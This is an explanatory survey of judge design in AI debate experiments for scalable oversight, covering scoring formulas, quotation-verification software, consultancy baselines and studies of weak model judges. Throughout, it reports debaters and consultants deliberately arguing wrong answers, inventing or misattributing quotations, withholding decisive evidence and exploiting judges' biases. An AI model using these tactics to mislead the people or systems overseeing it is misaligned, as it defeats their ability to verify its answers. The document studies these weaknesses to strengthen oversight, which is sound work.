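# Judge design, training and verification aids in AI debate experiments

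## What the judge does in a debate experiment

Debate is a method of scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI models supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are. Two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. In most recent experiments, the debaters are copies of one language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), and the judge is a person or a weaker model.

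### Why everything passes through the judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks that a person cannot judge directly. On easy tasks, such as labelling a picture, a person can show the machine what to do. On harder tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good result. On the hardest tasks, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for a person to spot. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong and may need a critic of its own. Debate continues this chain of criticism until it reaches a point that a person can settle.

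"AI safety via debate" describes a game in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. If the debate stopped there, the judge would pick Alaska, but Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument to its end, not weigh every merit of both places.

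The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. A judge limited to quick computations can check a single proposed solution, which covers the class of problems called NP. If the same judge rules on a debate between perfect players, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger. But the judge in that theorem is an algorithm that applies its rule without error, while people and language models make mistakes.

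In the experiment in "AI safety via debate", the judge was a program that classified handwritten digits from six pixels of the image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to choose the pixels.

The judge matters even more once debate becomes a training method, because training then rewards a debater only for winning the verdict. If the judge favors long speeches, training will produce long speeches. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this failure judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They also showed debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to several model judges, and the effect on accuracy varied by judge. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before the debates and 90% after them. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, although a fall of that size could be chance (p = 0.068).

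The judge's strength also affects how many speeches a debate needs. *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, or RLAIF, trains a model on another model's verdicts. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and limiting its reply to under fifty words. With this judge, a speech and a reply worked better than a speech alone, and a third speech, in which the first debater answered the reply, improved results further. With the normal judge, the third speech brought no gain in preliminary runs.

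### One question as a debate

To score a judge, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Many use a hidden-information setting, in which the debaters can read a source text that the judge cannot. The usual source is QuALITY, a dataset of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates in this setting with people in every role and published some of the transcripts.

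One question is why Pashkov, the Russian spy in the science-fiction story "The Cool War", sold small arms to the Cubans. Answer A is that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The dataset records A as the correct answer, or gold label.

The judge, who had not seen the story, began at 50% for each answer. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. Debater A quoted a report that two Cuban agents, now under arrest, blamed "a fat little Russian" for framing them. Debater B quoted Pashkov at the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B, then asked A whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov and why an ambulance mattered, and asked B to quote the sale scene in full.

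In the second round, A answered both questions with quotations. Pashkov describes himself as short and fat, and he needed the ambulance to change places with an American colonel in a hospital. B quoted more about the sale and appealed to the alliance between Russia and Cuba. The judge then put the probability that A was right at 60%, but asked how Pashkov had framed anyone.

In its third speech, A supplied the missing fact that Pashkov had taken an invoice from the Cubans and left it in a stolen car, where it later turned up as evidence of their ammunition. A added that this happened after the conversation B kept quoting. B spent the round on the sale scene the judge had asked for, but that scene includes Pashkov pocketing the invoice. The judge noted that B had contested none of A's evidence, gave A 99% and ended the debate.

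### The same question as a consultancy

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. For "The Cool War", the consultant had to defend B, the wrong answer.

For most of the session's eleven speeches, the judge stayed at or near 50%. After the fourth, the judge asked what a dishonest debater would cite in favour of A. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest and said A was hard to argue for, but left out the frame-up. The judge later asked for the first 500 characters of the story and then the last 500. The consultant provided both, but neither contains the planted invoice, and the consultant's plot summary also omitted it. The judge finally put 60% on B, the wrong answer, while suspecting there was still evidence they hadn't seen.

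Michael and colleagues chose this question because the debate succeeded where the consultancy failed, so the pair shows how a judge can go wrong but not how often. Their error analysis found that in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, partly to keep the comparison with debate even. In a debate one side is always right, so a judge who learns nothing will score about 50%. If consultants were right in 80% of sessions, a judge could score 80% by agreeing with all of them.

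The other reason is that consultancy resembles how chatbots are trained and used. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of this, in which the expert openly tries to mislead in half the sessions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday chatbot use has a similar structure, in which one person questions one model and decides whether to accept its answer.

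Consultancy is a worst case, which makes it easy to beat. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, say it is probably a weak baseline because a real assistant may be right far more than half the time. They also ran open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to argue for, to measure how much a protocol would amplify the expert's existing mistakes.

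### The two main designs

Most of the detailed evidence on judges comes from two experiments. Michael and colleagues used human debaters and human judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. The models date from 2023, so their scores reflect what models could do then.

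| | Human debaters (2023) | Model debaters (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team; GPT-4 in separate sessions | GPT-4-Turbo in the main comparison; also GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and Mixtral 8x7B |
| Judges | The same 19 people | 21 paid annotators; GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral 8x7B |
| Speeches | Openings at the same time, then in turn | At the same time in every round |
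| Rounds | The judge decides; on average 2.7 in human debates and 4.0 in human consultancies | Three |
| Limit per speech | 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotation; double for a consultant | 150 words; 300 for a consultant |
| Size | 413 sessions, including 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies | 953 human judgements on 47 test questions; up to 400 questions for model judges |

The consultant's double allowance keeps the amount of text in each round the same under both protocols. Without it, debate might outperform consultancy simply because the judge had more to read.

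Both teams took their questions from the hardest part of QuALITY, where most annotators with 45 seconds to look at the text chose wrongly and annotators with unlimited time chose correctly. Each question has four answers, and the teams kept the correct one and the wrong one that annotators had rated the best distractor. They used only old science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, so that general knowledge would not help. It rarely helped in the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, where the judge's opening estimate lay between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases. Because people remember what they have read, Khan and colleagues could not give a judge the same story twice, which left 200 usable questions for all their human experiments.

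The judges' working conditions differed more between the two experiments than the materials did. In the 2023 experiment, the judge gave a probability after every round, questioned the debaters and chose when to stop. Judges saw the right answer after each session and discussed their mistakes in regular meetings. They also took turns as debaters, so they knew the debaters' tactics first-hand. In the 2024 experiment, the annotators only judged, and after their initial training they never learned whether their judgments were right.

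Khan and colleagues also varied whether the human judge could ask questions. In their static protocols, the judge reads a finished transcript and decides. For static consultancy, that transcript already includes GPT-4-Turbo's questions to the consultant. In the interactive protocols, the judge can comment or ask questions between rounds. To make the debaters more persuasive, the team used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N arguments and a scoring model keeps the one it rates most persuasive. N was 16 in the main human test.

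Each experiment has a weakness in its comparison of debate with consultancy. Michael and colleagues added consultancy only in June 2023, four months into data collection, when the mix of participants had changed. Debate's lead, 84% to 74%, remained statistically significant after controlling for who was judging, but only narrowly (p = 0.049). Khan and colleagues used models whose training favoured honesty. These models sometimes conceded when assigned the wrong answer, which makes the judge's decision easy, and the team worked hard on prompts to prevent this.

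Both experiments also give the debaters only one advantage, a text the judge cannot see. Khan and colleagues hid the text because debate had not helped when they tried GPT-4 debaters with Claude 2 as judge on general-knowledge questions, and because a judge that knows enough can disregard the transcript. Kenton and colleagues object that future systems will also surpass their supervisors in reasoning and skill, so they added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where judge and debaters see the same material. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses tasks whose answers the judge can check. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, on which many already held a view.

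### How experimenters score the judge

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the gold label, the answer recorded as correct. Where judges report probabilities, the answer with the higher probability counts as their choice. Some gold labels are doubtful. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, whether the recorded answers were right, and estimated from the replies that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%.

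Consultancy needs one more step, because judges do much better with an honest consultant than with a dishonest one. Khan and colleagues compute accuracy separately for the two assignments and take the plain average:

$$\text{consultancy accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{accuracy when the consultant is right} + \text{accuracy when the consultant is wrong})$$

Suppose a judge hears 30 consultants who argue for the right answer and 10 who argue for the wrong one, and decides correctly in 27 of the first group and 5 of the second. The raw score is 32 out of 40, or 80%. Averaging the accuracy for each group, 90% and 50%, gives 70%. This is fairer because the raw score is higher only because more of the consultants happened to be honest. A judge who believes every consultant gets 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. Kenton and colleagues avoid the imbalance by running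 every question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one.

A judge's accuracy in a debate means little unless we know how well the judge would do without the debate. A naive judge sees only the question and the answers, with no arguments and no source text. A model that does well under these conditions may have seen the story in its training data. In the test by Khan and colleagues, naive models scored 48% and naive people 60%, so the wording of the questions presumably helped people somewhat. An informed judge reads the whole text. The informed model scored 92.5%. The team did not test informed people and instead used a figure of 89% from QuALITY's creators. Carro and colleagues, whose experiment has no hidden text, get their baseline by asking judges for an answer before the debate as well as after it.

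Performance gap recovered combines these figures. It is the share of the distance between the naive and the informed judge that a protocol closes:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{protocol accuracy} - \text{naive accuracy}}{\text{informed accuracy} - \text{naive accuracy}}$$

If the naive judge scores 50%, the informed judge 90% and the judge of a debate 74%, the debate has recovered 24 of the 40 points between the naive and informed judges, or 60%. Khan and colleagues report the same figure for debate on their set of 400 questions.

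The measure is harder to interpret when the judge changes. A stronger model may guess better without the text, understand more with it and weigh arguments better, so all three scores can change at once. Judge accuracy can then rise while the share recovered falls. When the naive and informed scores are close, the denominator is small, and a few lucky verdicts can change the result a lot.

### Where an experimenter can change the judge

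The choices on the judge's side are these:

- what the judge can verify, for instance with software that matches quotations to the story
- the instructions, such as whether a debater caught in a lie loses automatically (the 2018 rule) or the judge just names the likelier answer
- which model judges, and whether it has had extra training on debates
- which people judge, and how much practice they get
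- how the judge earns points or pay
- whether the verdict is a bare choice or a probability
- whether the judge may ask questions and decide when to stop
- how many judges hear the case, and how the experimenter pools their verdicts

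## Tools that verify quotations for the judge

In a hidden-information setting, where the judge cannot read the story, a debater could falsely claim that its last page contains a confession, and the judge could not check. Experimenters limit this with software that compares quotations with the source text and shows the judge which ones are genuine.

### How the check works

Khan and colleagues prompt each debater to put quotations from the story between tags, short labels that mark where a quotation starts and ends. Their software strips punctuation from both the quotation and the story, converts them to lower case, and searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string. It then replaces the debater's tags with new ones that mark the quotation as verified if it finds a match and unverified if it doesn't. Human judges see verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

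Sometimes a debater forgets the tags and uses only quotation marks. The software skips these quotations, so they reach the judge unmarked. Model judges are instructed to treat them as unverified.

Suppose an invented story contains the sentence "Mara sealed the hatch, then woke the captain." A debater might quote it in three ways:

| What the debater writes | What the software does | What the judge sees |
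|---|---|---|
| With tags: "mara sealed the hatch then woke the captain" | Finds a match, because capitals and commas do not count | A verified quote |
| With tags: "Mara locked the hatch, then woke the captain" | Finds no match, because one word differs | An unverified quote |
| Without tags: "Mara sealed the hatch, then woke the captain" | Nothing | Ordinary quotation marks, which carry no guarantee |

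The check marks a copying error, such as "locked" for "sealed", the same way as a scene the debater made up. A quotation that skips a few words with an ellipsis also fails, because the words on either side of the gap are not next to each other in the story. In the last row, the debater copied the sentence perfectly but gets no credit for it.

The marks also affect the debaters. From the second round on, each debater can see which of its opponent's quotations matched, and its prompt suggests pointing out when the opponent offers no direct quotes. In best-of-N sampling, the software marks up every draft before the scoring model rates it, so drafts with failed quotations tend not to be chosen. Khan and colleagues found that debaters with best-of-N sampling used more verified quotes than the same models without it. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were verified. The Claude models of the time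 used more quotations, but shorter ones, and the weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations.

### How much a debater may quote

If debaters could quote without limit, they could eventually show the judge the whole story, and the experiment would no longer test whether debate helps a judge who hasn't read it. Michael and colleagues therefore capped what they call certified quotes at 250 of the 750 characters in a debater's turn. They chose these figures after pilot sessions, in which debaters did not always use up longer limits and struggled to write a coherent case within shorter ones. The average story has 27,700 characters, so the two debaters together could reveal at most 1.8% of it per round. Over a whole session, human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average and human consultancies 5.8%.

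The display also showed the judge where each quotation came from. Certified quotes appeared in yellow, with numbers giving their position in the story, and a side panel listed them in story order. Their positions mattered in the debate about "The Cool War", where the judge noticed that all of A's evidence came later in the story than B's.

Khan and colleagues limited only the total length of a speech and let the debaters decide how much of it to use for quotation. A 2023 Anthropic project used a very similar matching tool and set no limit on quotation while training debaters based on Claude 2. The team was ready to penalise debaters if they began to copy large parts of the text, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant throughout training.

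Some debaters quoted too little. In the sessions that Michael and colleagues ran, two human debaters together supplied 362 characters of new quotation per round, out of a possible 500, while two GPT-4 debaters supplied 127. Of the text that GPT-4 quoted, 35% had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for humans. Judges often complained that they could not get the model to quote new passages.

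Human consultants quoted the most new text, 402 characters per round. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants need more evidence because nobody else supports their claims. In a debate, a claim gains credibility when an opponent who has read the story fails to refute it. Judges in consultancies therefore saw more of the story than judges in debates, but still reached the right answer less often.

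### Quotations alone, arguments alone and both

The software checks only the quotations, not the debater's own prose around them. To find out how much each part matters, Khan and colleagues ran debate and consultancy in three versions. In one, the experts could only quote the story. In another, they could only argue, without the quotation tool, and in the third they could do both, as in the main experiment. GPT-4-Turbo served as both the judge and the experts, with best-of-16 sampling for the experts.

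Under both protocols, the judge did worst when it saw only arguments. An expert defending the wrong answer could then say almost anything about the story, and the judge had no text to check it against. Surprisingly, the judge did much better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together.

Khan and colleagues conclude that any free prose helps the side with the wrong answer. This is probably because the story was written without either debater in mind, and its text usually supports the right answer. An expert with the wrong answer who may only quote has to find a passage that seems to support it without explanation. If prose is allowed, the same expert can take a neutral passage and reinterpret it to fit. For example, a debater can quote "Mara sealed the hatch" and add that she did it to trap the crew.

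The team kept the prose anyway because people find it more natural to read and it is closer to how they use language models. The accuracy figures from the main experiment therefore come from a version that gives the wrong side this extra help. The team ran the three-way comparison only with a model judge, so it is less certain that people would also do better with bare quotations. People might find it hard to see why a passage matters without an explanation. But of the 16 human judges (out of 21) who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on quotes to decide.

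### Whether the judge pays attention to the marks

A verification tag adds only a few characters to the transcript, and a model judge can ignore it. Khan and colleagues tested whether judges do so by changing the tags in debates on 150 QuALITY questions while keeping the words of the speeches the same. In some copies they removed the tags, and in others they relabelled either the correct or the incorrect debater's verified quotes as unverified.

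If the judge uses the tags, its accuracy should rise when the team changes the incorrect debater's tags to unverified and fall when it changes the correct debater's. With the team's early prompts, accuracy stayed about the same whichever tags they changed, which means the judge found unverified quotations as convincing as verified ones. A debater could therefore have invented quotations without becoming less convincing, even when the software marked them as unverified.

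The team then made the prompt stricter. In the final version, they explained that an unverified quote does not match the story and that the judge should not trust it. They added that words in ordinary quotation marks count as unverified, and repeated the warning just before the judge answers. They also instructed the judge to consider each debater's strengths and weaknesses before choosing an answer, including whether verified quotes give it reason to trust that debater.

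With the stricter prompt, accuracy was high when the incorrect debater's quotes became unverified and low when the correct debater's did. The same tags had no visible effect under the earlier prompt. The team changed the explanation of the tags and the reasoning steps together, so the test does not show which change made the difference. The new prompt also did not make the judge fully reliable. Khan and colleagues list belief in unverified quotes among the biases of model judges, along with a preference for longer arguments, and say only that they worked on the prompts to reduce it.

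Kenton and colleagues later reused this solution, adapting the prompt for their reading-comprehension tasks and keeping the warning about unverified quotes almost word for word. A new judge model may still respond to the warning differently. Experimenters can test this without running new debates by altering the tags in old ones and having the model judge them again.

If a judge obeys the tags, one miscopied word can discredit an honest debater's true quotation. In a transcript from the 2023 Anthropic project, the key passage for the correct answer was marked unverified, while every quotation for the wrong answer was verified. But this risk hardly mattered in the human test by Khan and colleagues, where an honest expert's use of unverified quotes contributed to none of the wrong verdicts in debates and 3% of those in consultancies. The experts in that test were GPT-4-Turbo, which copied accurately.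 A looser match might be fairer with a model that copies less accurately, but it would also let through small changes that alter the meaning.

### What an exact match cannot show

A verified quote contains words that occur in the story, but the match does not show when they occur, who says them or whether they support the debater's point. Transcripts published by Khan and colleagues include examples of each problem.

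One debate was about the role a girl called Teena plays in the first two chapters of a story. Debater B said that a boy named Eddie teaches her about isotopes while they are hiking, and quoted a genuine passage in which Eddie explains how uranium atoms behave. Debater A replied that this conversation takes place at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is. The judge assigned 85% to A's answer, which was correct. The quotation tool had not caught B's mistake about the timing. The judge learned of it from A, who had also read the story. A display like the one Michael and colleagues used, with quotations in story order, would have given the judge another clue.

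Another debate concerned a man called Paul and his business in Tangier. In the story, Paul and the narrator tell each other why they have come to Earth. Paul is researching for a meat company, and the narrator is scouting for places to bring thrill-seeking tourists. The incorrect debater quoted the narrator's speech and attributed it to Paul. The correct debater objected, but kept repeating Paul's line about the meat company without the words that showed who was speaking. A slightly longer quotation, starting with the narrator's question to Paul, would have settled the dispute.

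The judge in that debate chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. The judge noted that no verified text showed who was speaking, but leaned towards the incorrect debater and gave as a reason that its passage was "already fully highlighted as a quote". The software had correctly confirmed the passage's wording, and the judge took this as support for the debater's claim about the speaker.

A complete quotation with a clear speaker may still not prove the point. One consultant argued that a man named Conners was angry because a senator had scolded him. As evidence, it quoted Conners telling off a subordinate for getting a senator's secretary drunk. The judge asked for a passage in which the senator speaks to Conners. The consultant admitted that the text described no such confrontation, and the judge put 85% probability on the other, correct answer. The judge could notice the missing evidence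 by comparing the quotation with the claim, without knowing anything else about the story.

Evidence that nobody quotes is harder to deal with. A different consultant had to explain why no one in a small town has heard of a man called Haron Gorka. The right answer is that he is a visitor from another star system. The consultant argued that he was using a false name and quoted several residents who did not know him. It left out a passage in which a character describes centuries of travel between the stars and complains about how demanding Haron is. The judge asked whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, but got no evidence either way and assigned a 55% probability to the wrong answer.

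The tool is also of little use when an expert claims that something is not in the story. In a consultancy about a crime-prevention agency, the consultant insisted that the text never mentioned brain implants. It was defending the right answer, but a dishonest consultant could have made the same claim, and a tool that matches quoted words against the text would have had no quotation to check. In a debate, the opponent can rebut such a claim by quoting a passage that contradicts it. If the opponent has every reason to find one and doesn't, that is some evidence that the claim is true. Quotation checks therefore leave a consultant more room to mislead than they leave a debater.

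### Wrong verdicts and badly chosen quotations

Both large experiments looked at why their judges had failed, and both found that the correct debater had often left good evidence unused. Khan and colleagues read all the cases in which a human judge chose wrongly, 161 out of 953. They recorded every error that contributed, so the percentages overlap:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
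|---|---|---|
| The correct expert chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| The right answer is hard to demonstrate with quotations | 26% | 5% |
| The right answer requires large inferences beyond the text | 14% | 4% |
| The judge could not get key evidence out of an incorrect consultant | – | 74% |

In many of the failed debates, the correct debater never quoted a passage from the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved something the opponent had said. In others, it kept repeating an old quotation when it needed a new one. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. They suspect this also explains why, with model judges, extending debates beyond one or two rounds did not improve accuracy and made the weaker judges less accurate. They think this decline would be smaller if the correct debater found the best passages.

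Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern with human debaters. The honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, compared with 20% for consultancies. The two teams defined their categories separately, so the difference between 46% and 67% doesn't reliably measure how much better people are at choosing quotations.

The percentages may also overstate how much a poor choice of quotations matters. The researchers knew the right answer and could consult the story, so they could easily see afterwards what the debater should have quoted. And they examined only wrong verdicts. If honest debaters chose poor passages just as often in the debates they won, those choices would not explain the losses. The transcripts make the explanation plausible, but testing it would require replacing the bad quotation with a good one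 and asking new judges to decide the debate.

If the explanation holds, better models should lead to better verdicts, because they will find the decisive passage more often. Michael and colleagues caution that dishonest debaters will improve as well. In roughly a quarter of the failed debates in Khan and colleagues' experiment, there may have been no decisive passage to find. Some answers depend on the tone of a whole story or on something a character never says, which a quotation of a few lines cannot show.

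### When there is no single text to check

Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is right, and the judge could not detect this. They expect useful forms of debate to rely on some kind of evidence, though each field would need its own tools. A debate about physics could use experimental data, and one about mathematics might need simulators. Michael and colleagues suggest that debates about computer programs should let the judge see the code run. On some tasks, judges can also check an answer themselves, so they depend less on quotations.

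Two difficulties remain even with better tools. The stories in these experiments run to about 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while a question in science might depend on hundreds of papers. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work as well with so much more text to quote from. A model may also know something from its training without being able to point to a source, which leaves no quotation for the software to verify.

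A matching quotation means less when the evidence comes from many sources, because an exact match doesn't show that a source is trustworthy. Everyone in a QuALITY debate accepts that the story settles the question, but a debater on the open web can accurately quote a false claim. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debaters may highlight evidence and cite web addresses. The prompt instructs the model judge to evaluate the credibility of the cited sources and to ask debaters for specific evidence behind their main claims.

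This kind of task was still difficult for model judges in 2026. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes an entry to Touché, a research competition on computer argumentation. The entry used language models to rate responses in debates that draw on retrieved documents. One of the four ratings, Quality, covered whether a response was factually correct and supported by the retrieved evidence. The strongest models agreed closely with one another, but their consensus matched the official results less well on Quality than on any other rating. According to the paper, judges can agree that a response is convincing when the evidence does not support it, so adding model judges does not replace checking the sources.

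## Judges who check claims and judges who take them on trust

In some debate experiments, the judge has the whole problem and the proposed answer, and could in principle check the answer alone. Debate is useful here only if it helps the judge find errors it would otherwise miss. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges on such tasks did not consistently do better with debate than by answering the question directly. In May 2026, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal tried to find out which judges benefit and why, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

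### A proposer and a critic

In their experiment, one copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. Both then give two more speeches, writing at the same time in each round. The weaker model, as judge, reads everything and decides whether the proposer's answer is correct.

In the debates on QuALITY, each side had to defend an assigned answer. In this experiment, nobody has to argue for an answer they think is wrong, and the critic can win by agreeing with a correct solution. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. The team also ran a short version of each protocol. In the short consultancy, the judge sees only the answer, and in the short debate it also sees the critic's opening.

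The tasks are 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. The answer is correct only if every cell is right.

The team chose these tasks partly because their answer keys are reliable. Their earlier debates used BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks. After those debates, judges endorsed 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The team traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. For instance, one test required three files in the same folder to have the same name. An automated review of all 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks found problems in 57%.

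### Scoring a judge when most answers are right

The proposers were right more often than not, so a judge could get a decent accuracy score by approving everything. The team therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and takes the average. For correct answers, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of correct answers the judge endorses, *FP* the number of wrong answers it endorses and *FN* the number of correct answers it rejects. For incorrect answers the formula is the same, but *TP* counts the wrong answers the judge rejects, and the two kinds of error trade places.

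If the proposer is right on 608 of 1,000 problems and the judge endorses every answer, the judge's accuracy is 60.8%. Its F1 is 0.756 for correct answers and zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

Macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly, as a researcher who had worked on earlier debate studies pointed out in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's post about the experiment. Two judges who guess at random can therefore get different scores if one approves more often. Consultancy made judges approve more often. In one code pairing, the judge endorsed 86.4% of answers after consultancy and 79.0% after debate.

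The team replied that random guessing at those two rates would score 0.487 and 0.498, a difference of about one point, while the measured difference was 14 points. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three pairings where macro-F1 rose, so the choice of measure does not explain the result.

### Where debate helped

The team tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge from the same model family. The last column gives the share of all verdicts in which the judge endorsed a wrong answer.

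| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Macro-F1, consultancy → debate | Wrong answers endorsed, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 0.692 → 0.833 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 0.766 → 0.906 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 0.615 → 0.773 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
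| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 0.777 → 0.791 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | 0.741 → 0.739 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings. In the other two, the change was indistinguishable from zero, though the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about three to five points.

Where debate helped, judges endorsed fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more valuable kind of improvement when the verdicts are used to train a model, because endorsing a wrong answer rewards bad reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

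However, consultancy itself pushes judges towards approval. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, 16.0% of its verdicts endorsed a wrong answer and 21.0% rejected a right one. After it heard the proposer's defence, wrong rejections fell to 2.5% but wrong endorsements rose to 27.7%. Debate reduced wrong endorsements to 18.5%, still slightly more than with no speeches. The judge therefore improved on judging alone by accepting right answers it would otherwise have rejected.

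Giving the judge more to read does not by itself explain the gains on code. When the team used two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, the larger Qwen judge performed no significantly differently than with a single consultant, and the smaller one's macro-F1 fell by 5.6 points.

### A critic who knows better than the judge

Models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, and this was true of the debaters in all five pairings in this experiment. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone and scored 76% to 91% when checking answers. Debate helped in only three of the pairings, so the debaters' advantage at checking cannot explain why it helped in those and not in the other two.

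The pairings where debate helped differed from the others in the critic's lead over the judge. The team measured this lead by scoring the critic's decisions to agree or disagree and comparing that score with the judge's score on the answer alone. Based on the published error rates, the critic led by about 19 points of macro-F1 in the larger Qwen pairing, 18 in the Gemini pairing and 12 in the Claude pairing. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. Where debate helped, the judge's final score came within three points of the critic's.

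The team then gave the larger Qwen pairing's transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B. Its macro-F1 after consultancy was 0.805, well above the smaller judge's 0.692, but its score after debate was 0.837, almost the same as the smaller judge's. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge could find more of the errors without a critic.

A simpler prompt also reduced debate's advantage over consultancy. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example of its own. Without these instructions, the smaller judge did better after consultancy and about the same after debate, so the gap shrank to 7.3 points. The team treats this as the safer estimate for the pairing. With both the stronger judge and the simpler prompt, the gap was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

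### Reading the verdicts for signs of checking

The second condition the team identified is how the judge handles criticism. The judge can test whether an objection is correct, or summarise it as testimony and decide whom to believe.

To measure this, the team had Claude Opus read the judges' written verdicts and fill in a questionnaire about each one. A judge counted as verifying if it did its own work, such as tracing the program on an input, building a counterexample or deriving a puzzle's rule from the examples. Repeating a debater's claim as if it were a check counted as a shortcut. The review covered all the logic verdicts and, for code, a sample of about 20 verdicts from each combination of right or wrong answer and endorsement or rejection.

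This table shows how often judges verified when their verdict was correct:

| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges did much less checking once a critic was involved. Their macro-F1 hardly changed, perhaps because they replaced their own checking with the opinion of a critic that was about as reliable as they were.

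One of the programming problems shows how a critique can help. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was below *n*. With three nodes, it would accept a total of 3, although the minimum is 5. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the answer without a debate, it traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, found no error and endorsed the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the minimum. The judge derived that minimum itself, traced the impossible request and rejected the program.

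The gpt-oss-20B judge failed on a simpler point. For the input 0, the correct output was 1, but the proposer's program printed 4. The critic identified this input but wrongly said the program would print 0. The judge then wrote a table of checks, where it claimed that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. The judge endorsed the program with 99% confidence, although the program has no such rule.

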